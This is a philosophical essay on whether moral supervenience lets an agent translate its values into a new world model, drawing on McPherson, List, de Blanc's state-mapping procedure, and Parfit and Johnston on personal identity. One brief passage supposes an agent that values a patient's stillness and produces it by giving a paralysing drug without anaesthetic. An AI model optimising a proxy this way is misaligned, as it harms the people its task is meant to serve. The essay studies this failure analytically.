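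This handles Sturgeon's case. "Pleasant" is a descriptive word, at least for someone who holds that theory, so pleasantness is in the base even if "good" also picks it out. The thesis also doesn't look trivial, because the two lists of predicates are different. Jackson uses it to argue that moral properties are descriptive properties, an argument that belongs with Parfit's account. Campbell Brown, in *A New and Improved Supervenience Argument for Ethical Descriptivism* (2011), remarks that Jackson's argument takes a "linguistic detour" between a metaphysical starting point and a metaphysical conclusion.

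The detour is risky because a language may not have enough words. Suppose bats can suffer in two ways that no human has ever felt or named, and that one is much worse than the other, though no more intense. Two worlds might differ only in which way the bats suffer. English has an evaluative predicate for the difference, since one world is worse, but it might have no descriptive predicate for it.

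Pekka Väyrynen has defended a view that leads to a second difficulty. Evaluation may belong to what a speaker does with a whole sentence, and not to the meanings of particular words. One person can say "He is careful with money" as praise and another as a complaint. If evaluation generally works like this, there may be no clean way to divide predicates into Jackson's two lists.

### Two attempts at a neutral base

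Ridge combines two of these candidates. He holds that two possible worlds cannot differ in their normative properties without also differing in either their non-normative or their descriptive properties. Normative properties include moral ones and any others that bear on what people ought to do.

He argues that everyone should accept at least one half of this. The only reason he can find to reject a non-normative base is a theory, like the one about pleasantness, that identifies normative properties with descriptive ones. People who hold such a theory will accept a descriptive base, since everything supervenes on itself. People who reject a descriptive base do so because they don't believe in the division between descriptive and normative. They can't hold a theory that relies on that division, so they have no reason to reject a non-normative base.

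McPherson found a gap in this. A naturalist might identify goodness with pleasantness and also doubt, as Sturgeon does, that anyone can sort predicates the way Jackson needs. That naturalist would have a reason to reject each half.

McPherson's own repair starts from the non-naturalist belief that moral properties are *sui generis*, meaning that they neither reduce to properties of other kinds nor form a continuous family with them. He calls a property "ethically involving" if it is a sui generis moral property or if a full definition of it would have to mention one. Every other property is a base property, so the base includes pleasantness and what the gods do to each other. If goodness just is pleasantness, then goodness is not sui generis, and its being in the base is not a problem.

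A reviewer of McPherson's paper wondered about two worlds that differ only in that one contains an essentially good being. McPherson replied that such a being must have dispositions to help others and avoid harming them. These dispositions are base properties, so if the worlds are alike in all base respects, the other world also contains a being with these dispositions, and that being is good too.

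McPherson claims that at least all moral realists should accept supervenience on this base, and Roberts uses almost the same base for the same reason. But McPherson accepts that his thesis allows the moral significance of the Rwandan genocide to depend on the location of one atom on Mars. He doesn't want to exclude such absurdities, because deciding which properties are morally relevant would mean taking sides in ethics. That choice is fair for his purposes, but not for those of someone translating values into a new world model.

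Naturalists also get very little from the thesis. If naturalism is true, no moral property is sui generis, so all moral properties are in the base and supervene on themselves. A complete base description of the child's burn would already include how bad it was. The base-to-value function would correctly return "bad" for that description, but nobody could have supplied the input without knowing the output. The thesis has real content for non-naturalists, but the definition specifies only what the base leaves out and gives no list of base properties against which an agent could compare its old and new models.

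### Whether everyone has a reason to accept the same thesis

Sturgeon concluded from these difficulties that philosophers who seem to agree about supervenience really hold several different theses, each resting on its defender's own metaphysics. He calls such theses "parochial". He accepts, for example, that moral facts supervene on natural facts, but his reasons for this are his reasons for being a naturalist, and a theist who thinks that God's wishes matter morally does not have those reasons. He thinks the version closest to general acceptance puts all facts in the base, including any moral ones, which makes it trivial for everyone who believes in moral facts.

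McPherson answers with an argument from cases. It seems impossible for a world to be exactly like ours except that its counterpart of the Rwandan genocide, with the same killings and suffering, was morally wonderful. It seems equally impossible for two everyday promises to differ only in whether it is wrong to break them, so the judgement does not come from anything peculiar to genocide. We could accept an endless list of separate impossibilities, but a single thesis that covers them all is more economical. Naturalists and theists can both follow this reasoning.

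The argument is good, but it supports only a wide base. Each case holds "everything else" fixed, and people who consider it don't decide whether that includes gods. When they think about gods, the same method counts against the natural base, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Väyrynen, in *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, supports Sturgeon on a closely related claim, that moral and other normative facts hold solely in virtue of natural facts. Without arguing that the claim is false, he argues that nobody has adequately justified it using only premises that more or less everyone who accepts it could also accept.

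Sturgeon's point is more damaging for value translation than for most debates among philosophers. A naturalist can keep using a parochial supervenience thesis as long as she remains a naturalist. But an agent in an ontological crisis may be giving up the metaphysics that supported its thesis. If it believed that moral facts supervene on natural facts only because it thought there could be no other facts, then a discovery that makes it doubt this also undermines its belief in supervenience, just when it needs guidance.

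### Present and final science

Atiq notes that philosophers have defined natural properties both by the current sciences and by sufficiently idealised ones. Neither definition gives someone what they need to carry values over from one world model to another.

If, first, the base consists of the properties that present scientists recognise, a change in science can refute the supervenience thesis. Suppose two cooks each drop a lobster into boiling water, and the lobsters' nervous systems are alike in every way we can now measure. Later, researchers discover a feature of nervous tissue on which pain depends, and only one of the lobsters had it. The cooks' acts were alike in all the properties that scientists recognised at the time, but only one caused agony. If that difference matters morally, the moral facts never supervened on those properties.

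Today's list of facts may not be final. It might be nearly complete, which is good enough for many purposes, such as building bridges. But a fact missing from the list could be minor by the standards of physics or biology and still determine whether a creature suffers or feels nothing.

Suppose instead that the base consists of whatever the final, true description of the world contains. No discovery can refute this version, because anything that turns out to matter will be in the final description. For the same reason, it implies nothing about agents' current models, so the cooks can't use it to work out whether their description of the lobsters is complete enough to settle the moral question.

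Joseph Raz raised a similar difficulty about language, which Roberts (2023) reconstructs in *The Truth in ‘The Truth in Particularism’*. People have the words and concepts they do by historical accident. They learn evaluative words from examples and from other evaluative words, not through non-evaluative ones, so it would be a surprising coincidence if today's evaluative words varied in step with today's non-evaluative ones. At best the two vocabularies would match in some ideal or extended language. But nobody speaks that language, and a match within it cannot explain why people now count one decision as fair and another as unfair.

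We might try to build such a language by adding non-evaluative words to English until every evaluative difference matched a non-evaluative one. Raz replied that somebody could then add more evaluative words until some evaluative difference again had no match.

Raz extended the argument to properties, on the ground that the criteria for telling properties apart depend on a conceptual scheme. A realist can reply that the feature that distinguished the two lobsters was there before anyone had a concept of it, and that supervenience might hold for such features whether or not people ever learn of them. In *The Irrelevance of Supervenience*, the 2025 version of her essay, Roberts states Raz's conclusion as the claim that if there is a true supervenience thesis, we do not now have access to it. Someone choosing a translation now can therefore accept the realist's reply and still be unable to use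 the thesis to make the choice.

### Losing a belief in souls

Supervenience is a claim about the world, while premise B is a claim about two models of it. On a weak reading of the premise, both models are attempts to describe the same world. This is true, and it is enough to show that replacing a model doesn't change the moral facts. On a strong reading, both models state the base facts correctly. An agent needs the strong reading to work out values from the states in its model, but no supervenience thesis implies it. A model that is accurate but leaves out detail might come close enough to stating the base facts, as the next section discusses, but a model that contains things that don't exist does worse.

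Suppose a nurse believes that every living human being has an immaterial soul, which does all the thinking and feeling. She believes that animals have no souls and feel nothing. She thinks that hurting or killing people is wrong because of what it does to their souls. One of her patients will never regain consciousness, but she believes that his soul is still aware, and she cares for him as she does for everyone else. Then she comes to believe that there are no souls.

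She could translate her values in several ways. She might decide that nothing she valued exists, and that none of her patients matters. She might transfer her concern to thinking and feeling, because she believed that souls did both. The unconscious patient would then matter less than he used to, and a dog would matter more. Or she might transfer it to living human beings, because she believed that all of them, and nothing else, had souls. This would leave the standing of both the patient and the dog unchanged. She never had to choose under her old model, because in it awareness, living human beings and souls always occurred together.

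Supervenience is compatible with all three. She can't tell from her old values which of them fits the moral facts, because she stated those values for people with souls. If souls are among the base facts, then a ward whose patients have souls and a ward whose patients don't have different base facts, so supervenience leaves open whether the two wards are morally alike.

Her old values may even have been right about worlds with souls. If such worlds are possible, the base-to-value function covers them, and damaging a soul might be terrible there. But she will never need that part of the function, because nothing she can do will bring about a world with souls. If souls are impossible, the function has no such part for her to have known.

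She could conclude much more if moral facts supervene on natural facts. Suppose the patients' bodies and behaviour would be the same with or without souls. Then the two wards would be alike in all natural respects, and so they would have to be alike morally. If her old verdicts were correct for the ward with souls, she could keep all of them for the ward without souls, including any about the unconscious patient.

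But she could do so only because the natural base implies that the presence of souls makes no moral difference, which contradicts her original view. It also implies that a world in which souls suffer forever after death is no worse than a naturally identical world without souls. Anyone who thinks souls are possible has the same reason to reject that base here as in the case of Klagge's gods.

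## Coarse and fine descriptions of the same world

An accurate world model can leave things out, as a street map leaves out trees. The nurse who believed in souls had a false model, but many changes of world model only add detail to a true one. Premise B of the supervenience proposal looks safest in these cases, because both models describe the same world and the new one describes more of it.

The old values may still fail to carry over. Suppose a surgeon's model contains the state a, "the patient lies still throughout the operation", and she values it highly. A finer model divides a into two states. In f₁ the patient is unconscious. In f₂ he is awake and in pain, but a drug has paralysed him, so he cannot move or cry out. The surgeon now needs values for f₁ and f₂.

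### From coarse values to fine ones

When a new model only adds detail, a map p takes each fine state to the coarse state that contains it. Here p(f₁) = p(f₂) = a.

Much of Christian List's account of levels concerns maps like this one. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) sorts a set of possibilities into groups and treats the members of each group as equivalent. Each way of sorting is a level, and one level is coarser than another if it merges some of the other's groups and splits none of them. The idea comes from David Lewis, who called such a sorting a "subject matter". If the subject matter is the seventeenth century, two worlds are in the same group when their seventeenth centuries are duplicates, whatever else happens in them. Some economists and psychologists describe awareness in the same way. On their account, an agent is aware of a feature only if it can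 distinguish worlds that have the feature from worlds that lack it. In this sense, the surgeon with the coarse model is unaware of whether her patients are conscious.

List also requires that the maps in a system of levels compose. If the system includes a map from physical states to chemical states and another from chemical states to biological states, it must also include the map from physical states to biological states that results from applying the first and then the second.

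The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose that the moral facts supervene on the coarse states, so that a function v gives each coarse state its value. (A single number per state will do for this purpose, though the moral facts may include much more.) Then the value of any fine state f in the domain of p is

V(f) = v(p(f)).

This follows because whenever f holds, the coarse state p(f) also holds, and every situation in which p(f) holds has the value v(p(f)). An agent that knows v and p therefore needs no other information to work out the value of f.

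Suppose the only thing that matters about a borrowed book is whether the borrower returned it on time. A finer model might describe the molecules in the paper and the borrower's route to the library. Every fine state in which the book came back on time would have the same value, whatever chemists discovered.

This is the result the realist was hoping for, but it requires the strong assumption that nothing the coarse model leaves out ever makes a moral difference. Premise A doesn't imply this, because the base-to-value function takes complete base descriptions as input, and a coarse state is an incomplete description. The surgeon could not have relied on this assumption, because her model left out whether the patient was in agony.

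### From fine values to coarse ones

Suppose instead that the moral facts supervene on the fine states, so that a function V gives each fine state its value. The coarse states then have values of their own only if V is constant within each of them. That is, for any fine states f and g,

if p(f) = p(g), then V(f) = V(g).

If this condition holds, we can define the value of a coarse state as the value of any fine state it contains, since they all have the same value. If the condition fails, some coarse state contains two fine states with different values. A function on coarse states that agreed with the fine values would have to give that state both values, so no such function exists.

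The surgeon's model fails the test. Let the true value of f₁ be 10 and the true value of f₂ be 2, which is still above zero because the operation succeeds. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients who lie still are in f₁ and 10 per cent are in f₂. (The figures are only for illustration.) No single number is correct for both states. The best that the surgeon can do, if she has to weigh a against other prospects, is to take the average:

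0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

This is 0.8 too low for f₁ and 7.2 too high for f₂.

While the surgeon can't tell the two states apart, she makes no mistake in using 9.2. If another method were certain to produce an outcome worth 9, she would be right to prefer a. But once a monitor shows that a patient is in f₂, preferring his state to an outcome worth 9 would be a serious error.

If she translates her old value by composition, she assigns 9.2 to both f₁ and f₂. She would then be indifferent between an unconscious patient and one in agony, so she would have no reason to give the second patient more anaesthetic.

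She can't work backwards from the average either. If x is the value of f₁ and y the value of f₂, her old value tells her only that

0.9x + 0.1y = 9.2.

The true values, 10 and 2, satisfy this equation. But so do 9.2 and 9.2, and so do 9 and 11, which would make it better for the patient to be awake. Even if her old value was as good as it could be, and she knows the probabilities exactly, she can't work out which of the two states is better.

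The average also depends on facts outside the state it describes. In a hospital where half of the motionless patients were awake, the average would be 6. A surgeon there should prefer the certain outcome worth 9, even though her model's description of her patients is the same.

This affects premise C, that a situation has the same value whichever model describes it. The premise is true of particular situations. For example, the situation of a patient who is awake and in pain is worth 2, whether or not anyone's model mentions consciousness. But an agent assigns values to the states in its model, and a coarse state covers many situations. The old value of the coarse state a is not the value of any situation it covers, so it is the wrong value for a translation to preserve.

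The surgeon can infer from supervenience that if f₁ and f₂ differ in value, they must also differ in some base respect, so a model that merges them has left out a base fact. She can't infer a difference in value from a base difference, since a base difference, such as the colour of the patient's socks, may not matter morally.

List's model of moral facts has the same structure. He represents a "normatively augmented" world as a descriptive world paired with a selection function, which determines what is permissible. Dropping the selection function maps each augmented world to a descriptive one, and if several selection functions are possible, many augmented worlds map to the same descriptive world. The descriptive level is then the coarse one, and it leaves out moral facts just as the surgeon's model leaves out consciousness. Premise A avoids this by holding the actual moral principles fixed.

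### Whether the agent can state the new values

Composition shows that the fine states have values, but the agent might have no way to express those values in its new vocabulary. List argues that this should be the normal situation. If there are infinitely many fine states, then there are uncountably many sets of them, which means more sets than natural numbers. English, like every familiar formal language, has only countably many sentences, so almost all of these sets have no sentence that describes them.

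If pain supervenes on the fine states, the coarse sentence "the patient is in pain" is true in a definite set of them. But it would be a "cosmic coincidence", in List's phrase, if the sentences of each higher-level science all matched sets that the lower-level language can describe.

Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, give an example in which the fine language has infinitely many basic sentences, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and the coarse language has only one, F. F is true exactly when all the P sentences are true, so the fine facts determine whether F is true. But every sentence in the fine language is finite, so it can contain only finitely many of the P sentences and can't express that all of them are true. An agent that valued F would have a definite value for every fine state, but no sentence of the fine language would pick out the states in which F is true.

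The counting argument doesn't show that pain is like F. People didn't pick their concepts at random from all the possible sets of fine states, so the fact that almost all sets are indescribable is weak evidence about the sets they have words for.

Dewar and colleagues also prove that supervenience does imply translatability for a large class of languages, under two conditions. The two levels must agree wherever their vocabularies overlap, and a single theory in the combined vocabulary must describe exactly the possible combinations of coarse and fine facts. List replies that the second condition comes close to assuming that we can already state laws connecting the two levels, such as which brain states are pains. He seems right that this limits the result's usefulness, because an agent that could state those laws would have finished most of its translation, and any other agent would have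 to find the laws first.

An agent that can't translate an old word into its new language could keep using the word alongside that language, as people already do with "pain".

### A procedure for finite models

So far the map p has been given as part of the example. De Blanc tries to find such a map when none is given. His procedure takes an old and a new model and has five steps.

1. Describe each model as a machine with a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each moment the agent acts, and the machine moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For each action x, a table of numbers Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and another table A gives the probabilities of the observations. A subscript 0 marks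 the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and observations.

2. Look for a map φ from new states to old states. It can be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by these probabilities. This is composition again, with φ in place of p.

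3. Look for a second map that goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly reverse φ.

4. Test the maps by making predictions. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead to similar observations.

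5. Add up the mismatches and choose the two maps that make the total as small as possible. The total is

 Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula has an extra factor in each, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible.)

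The procedure reflects three requirements. The map should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly match them if they have nearly the same structure. De Blanc expects the third requirement to be useful because two models of one reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other.

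De Blanc tests the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A computer program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It stopped at several different maps, and the first two columns below show the best one from ten runs. The third column gives the translated utilities for the original goal, and the last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old location 2.

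| New location | Old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the result is as expected, and the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc adds that translating a state and then back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends but less true of the middle location, which comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

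The other goal is harder. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in old location 2 because of a painting there that its sensors don't register. The map gives full utility to new location 2 and about half to the middle. But the painting hangs in one place, and the two models don't determine where. The middle gets about half because of how the two corridors fit together, not because of where the painting is.

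De Blanc's maps preserve, as far as possible, how states respond to actions and what the agent observes. The program finds a map by minimising a total that doesn't include the utility function, which is applied only once the map is complete. So the procedure carries values over correctly only if states that behave alike also have the same value.

This can fail for the surgeon's patients. If her old model contains only the state a, then both f₁ and f₂ correspond to a, and the procedure gives each of them a value of 9.2. Now suppose her old model already distinguishes f₁ from f₂ and assigns them the correct values, and her new model describes the same two conditions in terms of brain chemistry. Suppose also that she sees a motionless patient in both conditions and cannot move a patient from one to the other. Then two maps have a total mismatch of zero. One matches unconscious with unconscious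 and awake with awake. The other swaps them, which makes the patient in agony worth 10 and the unconscious one 2. The procedure has no basis for choosing between the two maps.

A defender of the procedure could reply that the surgeon's models are unrealistically simple. A patient who was awake will complain the next day, and a model that includes this observation breaks the tie. But suppose one of the drugs also erases the patient's memory of the operation. Then he will behave afterwards just as an unconscious patient would, even though his pain was still bad. A moral realist can say that f₁ and f₂ differ in a base property, as supervenience requires, but the procedure can use only differences that show up in actions and observations.

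De Blanc calls his procedure ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and hopes others will do better. Readers also expressed doubts in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical problems about choosing a world model remained open. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical (the divergence of P from Q can differ from that of Q from P). De Blanc partly makes up for this by testing the maps in both directions. The first objection is more serious, because a better measure of mismatch would still measure behaviour and observation.

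### Models that do not line up

A change of world model can do more than divide old states into smaller ones, and the composition result then covers less.

Some fine states may have no coarse counterpart. List's maps cover every fine state, but Dewar and colleagues argue that this should not be required. The state of a quantum vacuum determines no meaningful chemical facts, and the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere determines no biological ones. In such cases p is a partial map, and V(f) = v(p(f)) assigns no value to the states that p leaves out.

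Dewar and colleagues mention that the gap can be filled by adding a "null world" to the coarse level and sending all the leftover states there. They advise treating it as a technical convenience rather than a genuine possibility. That caution is especially important for values. Suppose an agent's old biological model represents suffering only in things made of cells, and its new chemical model includes a creature without cells that suffers. If the agent sends the creature to the null world and gives that world a value of zero, it treats the suffering as if it did not matter, only because the old model could not describe the creature.

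Conversely, some coarse states may have no fine counterpart, as the nurse's states with souls had none in her new model. When scientific theories fail to match like this, Dewar and colleagues suggest either removing the extra possibilities from the coarse theory or extending the fine theory to include them. The nurse took the first option. Someone very confident in her old values might instead wonder whether the new model was incomplete, though confidence in a value is weak evidence about physics.

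Sometimes neither model refines the other. List gives biology and geology as an example, since each presumably supervenes on physics but neither supervenes on the other. For a moral example, suppose an agent's old model sorts acts by intention, as kind or cruel, and its new one sorts them by outcome, as helpful or harmful. An act's outcome doesn't determine the intention behind it, so there is no map from the new states to the old ones.

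The agent can combine the two models. Dewar and colleagues, who credit List with the suggestion, do this by forming every pair of one state from each level, such as "kind and harmful" and "cruel and harmful". If the moral facts supervene on intentions alone, each pair has the value that its intention had in the old model. To get a value for "harmful" by itself, the agent has to go from the pairs to the new model, which works only if all harmful acts have the same value. They don't, because some were kind and some cruel. The agent can therefore keep its values if it keeps both models, but not if it discards the old one, which contains information it still needs.

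Even when a map exists, it may not be the only one. In another example from Dewar and colleagues, a fine model gives each person's preference score for each option, and a coarse model says only whether the person approves of it. We can connect them by choosing a threshold and counting any higher score as approval. Every threshold can reproduce all the possible patterns of approval, but a score of 6 counts as approval if the threshold is 5 and not if it is 7. An agent that wanted people to get options they approve of would therefore value the same fine state differently depending on the threshold. Composition gives a fine state a value only once something else has determined p, and the structure of the two models doesn't determine it here.

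Two models may also be connected only by probabilities. Suppose a doctor switches from sorting patients by disease to sorting them by symptoms, and seven out of ten patients with a certain rash have measles. If how badly off a patient is depends on the disease, one patient can be worse off than another with the same symptoms. So value doesn't supervene on the states of the new model, and the doctor can at most assign the rash an average value.

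That average at least reflects uncertainty about a fact, since each patient either has measles or doesn't. The 0.503 in de Blanc's corridor doesn't reflect this kind of uncertainty, because the middle location of the longer corridor isn't an old location that further investigation could identify. Averaging makes sense when one doesn't know which state one is in, but it is less clear that it makes sense for a state the old model never described.

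A coarse model can also contain probabilities that a finer one lacks. Suppose a nurse tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug, and thinks this is fair because each has an equal chance. A sufficiently fine model of the toss might be deterministic, with the coin's position and speed settling the result as soon as it left her hand. List argues that chance is relative to a level, and that real chance at a higher level is compatible with determinism at a lower one. If he is right, the toss can still be fair, but an agent that valued equal chances would have to look for them at the coarse level, because it would find none among the fine states.

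Finally, a coarse pattern may hold under familiar conditions but not under all possible ones. Drugs that paralyse muscles made f₂ a practical possibility. Before surgeons had them, a patient who lay still during an operation was almost certainly unconscious. If every motionless patient in that period had been in f₁, the value of a would have been exactly 10, and a surgeon who checked her values against thousands of operations would have found no exception.

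This pattern was neither metaphysically nor nomically necessary, because it depended on which drugs people happened to use. A coarse value is safe only if it is constant across all the fine states that could come about, including those the agent could bring about itself. An agent that valued stillness and looked for the easiest way to produce it might give the paralysing drug without the anaesthetic.

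### A world with no lowest level

There may be no finest level, so an agent may not be able to escape these problems by refining its model until no further detail remains. List notes that whenever scientists thought they had found the basic constituents of nature, they later found smaller ones. Atoms turned out to contain electrons, protons and neutrons, and physicists then found still smaller particles. He thinks it too speculative to infer from this history that the levels never end, but he argues that an endless series is coherent, and he quotes Ned Block's view that it is an open question whether there is a bottom level.

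Even in an endless series of finer descriptions, values may stop changing at some point. Suppose that nothing finer than the activity of nerve cells makes any difference to how bad a pain is. Then the badness of pain supervenes on that level and, by composition, on every level below it, however many there are. Different moral facts might be settled at different levels. The badness of a pain might depend on nerve cells, while the wrongness of breaking a promise might depend only on what people said and did.

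The alternative is that every level merges states that differ in value. The value of 10 for the surgeon's f₁ would then be an average too. f₁ might contain one state worth 12, with probability 0.75, and another worth 4, with probability 0.25. Each of these would divide again at the next level, so no model the agent could adopt would give the final value of any state.

Premise A can hold even in this case. It requires a function from complete base descriptions to moral facts. No single level in an endless series provides a complete description, but the whole series might. List uses an inverse limit, a mathematical construction that adds a hypothetical lowest level on which all the others supervene. In the standard version, each state at the added level is an endless sequence with one entry from every level, each contained in the one before it. The base-to-value function could take such a sequence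 as its input.

Dewar and colleagues correct List's claim that this construction is always available. It fails, for example, for two levels that supervene on nothing but themselves. It requires that any two levels both supervene on a common level, which itself supervenes on every other level on which they both supervene. A single endless chain meets this condition, because the finer of any two of its levels can serve as their common level. So the function could exist, but its input would be an infinite list that no agent could finish writing. List says that we need not treat the added level as more than a mathematical construct, but a realist who thinks that the moral facts depend on the whole list has to treat it as something more.

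Block's own interest in bottomless worlds concerns causation. Jaegwon Kim had argued that an event's lower-level cause excludes any distinct higher-level cause. If so, and if every level has another below it, then each cause is excluded by a lower one, and nothing causes anything. Block avoids this conclusion by denying that lower-level causes exclude higher-level ones, and List is sympathetic. Parfit and Johnston disagreed about whether the value of a fact must always lie in the lower-level facts that make it up. If it must, a similar regress threatens value.

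## Parfit and Johnston on whether value lies in the lower-level facts

Most people have a special concern for their own future. A woman who hears that someone will be in severe pain tomorrow will want to know whether it will be her. She is thinking in terms of the everyday world model, in which each person is a basic object that will either exist tomorrow or not. A finer model might describe only bodies, brains, memories and intentions. Derek Parfit thought such a model would show her concern to be misplaced, but Mark Johnston disagreed.

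### What survival consists in

Parfit (1995), in *The Unimportance of Identity*, imagines a machine called the Teletransporter. It destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the exact state of every cell, and a second machine on Mars uses the recording to build a perfect copy. Whoever wakes up on Mars seems to remember the traveller's whole life. Some people think the traveller has made a fast journey, while others think he has died and a replica has taken his place.

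Parfit and Johnston disagree about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is still the same ball.

Parfit defends *reductionism* about persons (though not about moral truths, which he takes to be irreducible). On this view, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of thoughts, experiences and other events. Her survival until tomorrow just consists in physical continuity, psychological continuity or both. Psychological continuity is made up of overlapping links, such as memories and lasting intentions. Beyond these facts, there is no further fact about whether she survives. If each person were instead an indivisible, immaterial soul, the traveller's fate would depend on where his soul went. Parfit thinks that this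 might have been true but that there is no good evidence for it.

Parfit accepts that persons exist. He says there were never any witches, only persecuted women, but he thinks persons are more like statues. Melting a bronze statue destroys the statue but not the bronze, so they are two different things, yet the statue does not exist separately from the bronze. Facts about identity have a similar status. Someone who knows that several trees grow together on a hill, and then learns that there is a copse there, learns something only about the word "copse".

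Suppose surgeons could replace any number of a man's cells with exact duplicates. He survives if they replace none, but many people would say that he doesn't if they replace them all. If survival were all or nothing, there would have to be an exact number of cells at which he ceased to exist. Nobody could discover that number, because whoever woke up would believe that he was the original patient. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question whether the man survived has no answer, and that we could know everything that happened without answering it. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) also holds that reality could be fully described in impersonal terms. If so, a world model with no persons in it could still be complete.

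### The division case

Some people have lost the use of half their brain, through a stroke or an injury, with little psychological change. Parfit supposes that either half of a patient's brain could support her whole mental life, and he compares two operations. In the single transplant, surgeons destroy one half and put the other into a body just like hers. In the double transplant, they put each half into such a body, and the two people who wake up both seem to remember her life. His argument has six steps.

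1. The patient survives the single transplant. She could survive with half a brain, and she could survive the transplant of her brain, so it would be unreasonable to deny that she could survive both together.

2. After the double transplant, she cannot be both of the people who wake up, because they are two people and she is one.

3. She cannot be just one of them either. She has the same relation to each, so nothing could make her one and not the other.

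4. So she is neither of them.

5. But her relation to each of them is the same as her relation to the survivor of the single transplant, and that relation contained everything that matters in survival.

6. So the double transplant preserves everything that matters, although she will not exist after it.

The case is awkward for anyone who carries the old value over by composition, giving each fine state the value of the coarse state that contains it. The double transplant falls under "I no longer exist", so it gets the value of death. This implies that a surgeon could save the patient's life by destroying one half of her brain and transplanting only the other.

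Parfit compares this mistake to one that parents might make in an imaginary community where all children are twins. A child without siblings would suffer psychological damage there, so people believe that every child must have a twin. If triplets are born, their parents have no reason to be upset that none of them has a twin, since this is only because each has two siblings instead of one.

Philosophers dispute steps 2 to 4. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, mentions David Lewis's view that two people shared the patient's body all along, in which case nobody ceases to exist. Johnston held that identity is indeterminate in cases of division, and that these cases have no implications for value in the actual world. *Johnston on fission* (2004) rejects the indeterminacy claim and argues that if division has no such implications, Johnston's reasons do not explain why.

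### Arguing from below and from above

Parfit has another argument, which does not depend on division, about what gives people a reason for special concern about their own future. Someone who would choose severe pain on any other day to avoid mild pain on a Tuesday would be irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it more. Many people think the fact that a pain will be *theirs* is a reason to care about it more. Parfit argues that it is not.

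(1) The fact of personal identity just consists in facts of other kinds.

(2) When a fact just consists in others, nothing but those others can matter, rationally or morally.

(3) So personal identity cannot matter. Only the facts in which it consists can.

Parfit applies the argument to a patient whose brain cells all have a defect that will eventually kill her. Surgeons can replace the cells with healthy copies. They could replace a hundredth of her brain in each of a hundred operations, or remove the whole brain before inserting any of the copies. She would end up with the same new cells either way. But if a person survives only if her brain does, she survives the gradual procedure, as a ship survives the replacement of its planks one by one, but not the sudden one. The difference between life and death then consists in the order in which the surgeons remove and insert cells. Parfit thinks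 that this order cannot matter in itself, and concludes that it does not matter that the patient would cease to exist.

Johnston called this an argument from below and replied with an argument from above in "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997). The collection containing his paper was so delayed that Parfit's answer came out two years before it. Johnston held that a higher-level fact can matter even if the lower-level facts do not matter in themselves. The lower-level facts then have a derived importance because they constitute something important. If the patient's survival matters, and it depends on the order in which surgeons remove and insert her cells, then the order matters too.

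Kowalczyk points out that an argument from below can just as well be run in reverse, so Parfit needs a further reason to prefer his direction. Johnston's direction resembles the default in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, where value carries over from a valued thing to whatever it turns out to consist of.

Neither direction of argument is plausible in every case. Parfit considers a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Her being alive just consists in the functioning of her heart and other organs. Someone arguing from above could say that it is good to be alive, so it is good for her heart to go on beating for as long as possible. Parfit argues that if her heartbeat is not good for her or anyone else, then it doesn't matter that she is still alive. Some people seem to agree, since their living wills ask doctors to stop their hearts if this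 happens to them.

The example of pain seems to support Johnston's view. Kowalczyk supposes that pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because they have a sheath. People who learned that pain was C-fibre firing would still think pain was important, so they would conclude that it matters which fibres are firing, even though whether a nerve fibre has a sheath seems unimportant in itself.

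Johnston's view allows him to reject some higher-level concerns. In *Reasons and reductionism*, Johnston (1992) says that the boundaries that go with our practical concerns are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets", provided those concerns "stand the test of criticism". He could accept that a concern to keep an unconscious patient's heart beating fails the test. But someone replacing a world model would then need to know what the test is, and whether it allows criticism based on lower-level facts.

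### Whether all value sinks to the particles

Johnston also objected that Parfit's argument proves too much. If everything is physical, as physicalism holds, then Johnston claimed that all facts just consist in facts about fundamental particles. Those facts do not matter in themselves, so by premise 2 nothing matters, including the pain of a child who burns her hand. Johnston thought this so absurd that we should reject the argument. The result is just as bad if there is no lowest level, because by premise 2 whether the facts at each level matter would depend on whether those at the next level down matter, without end.

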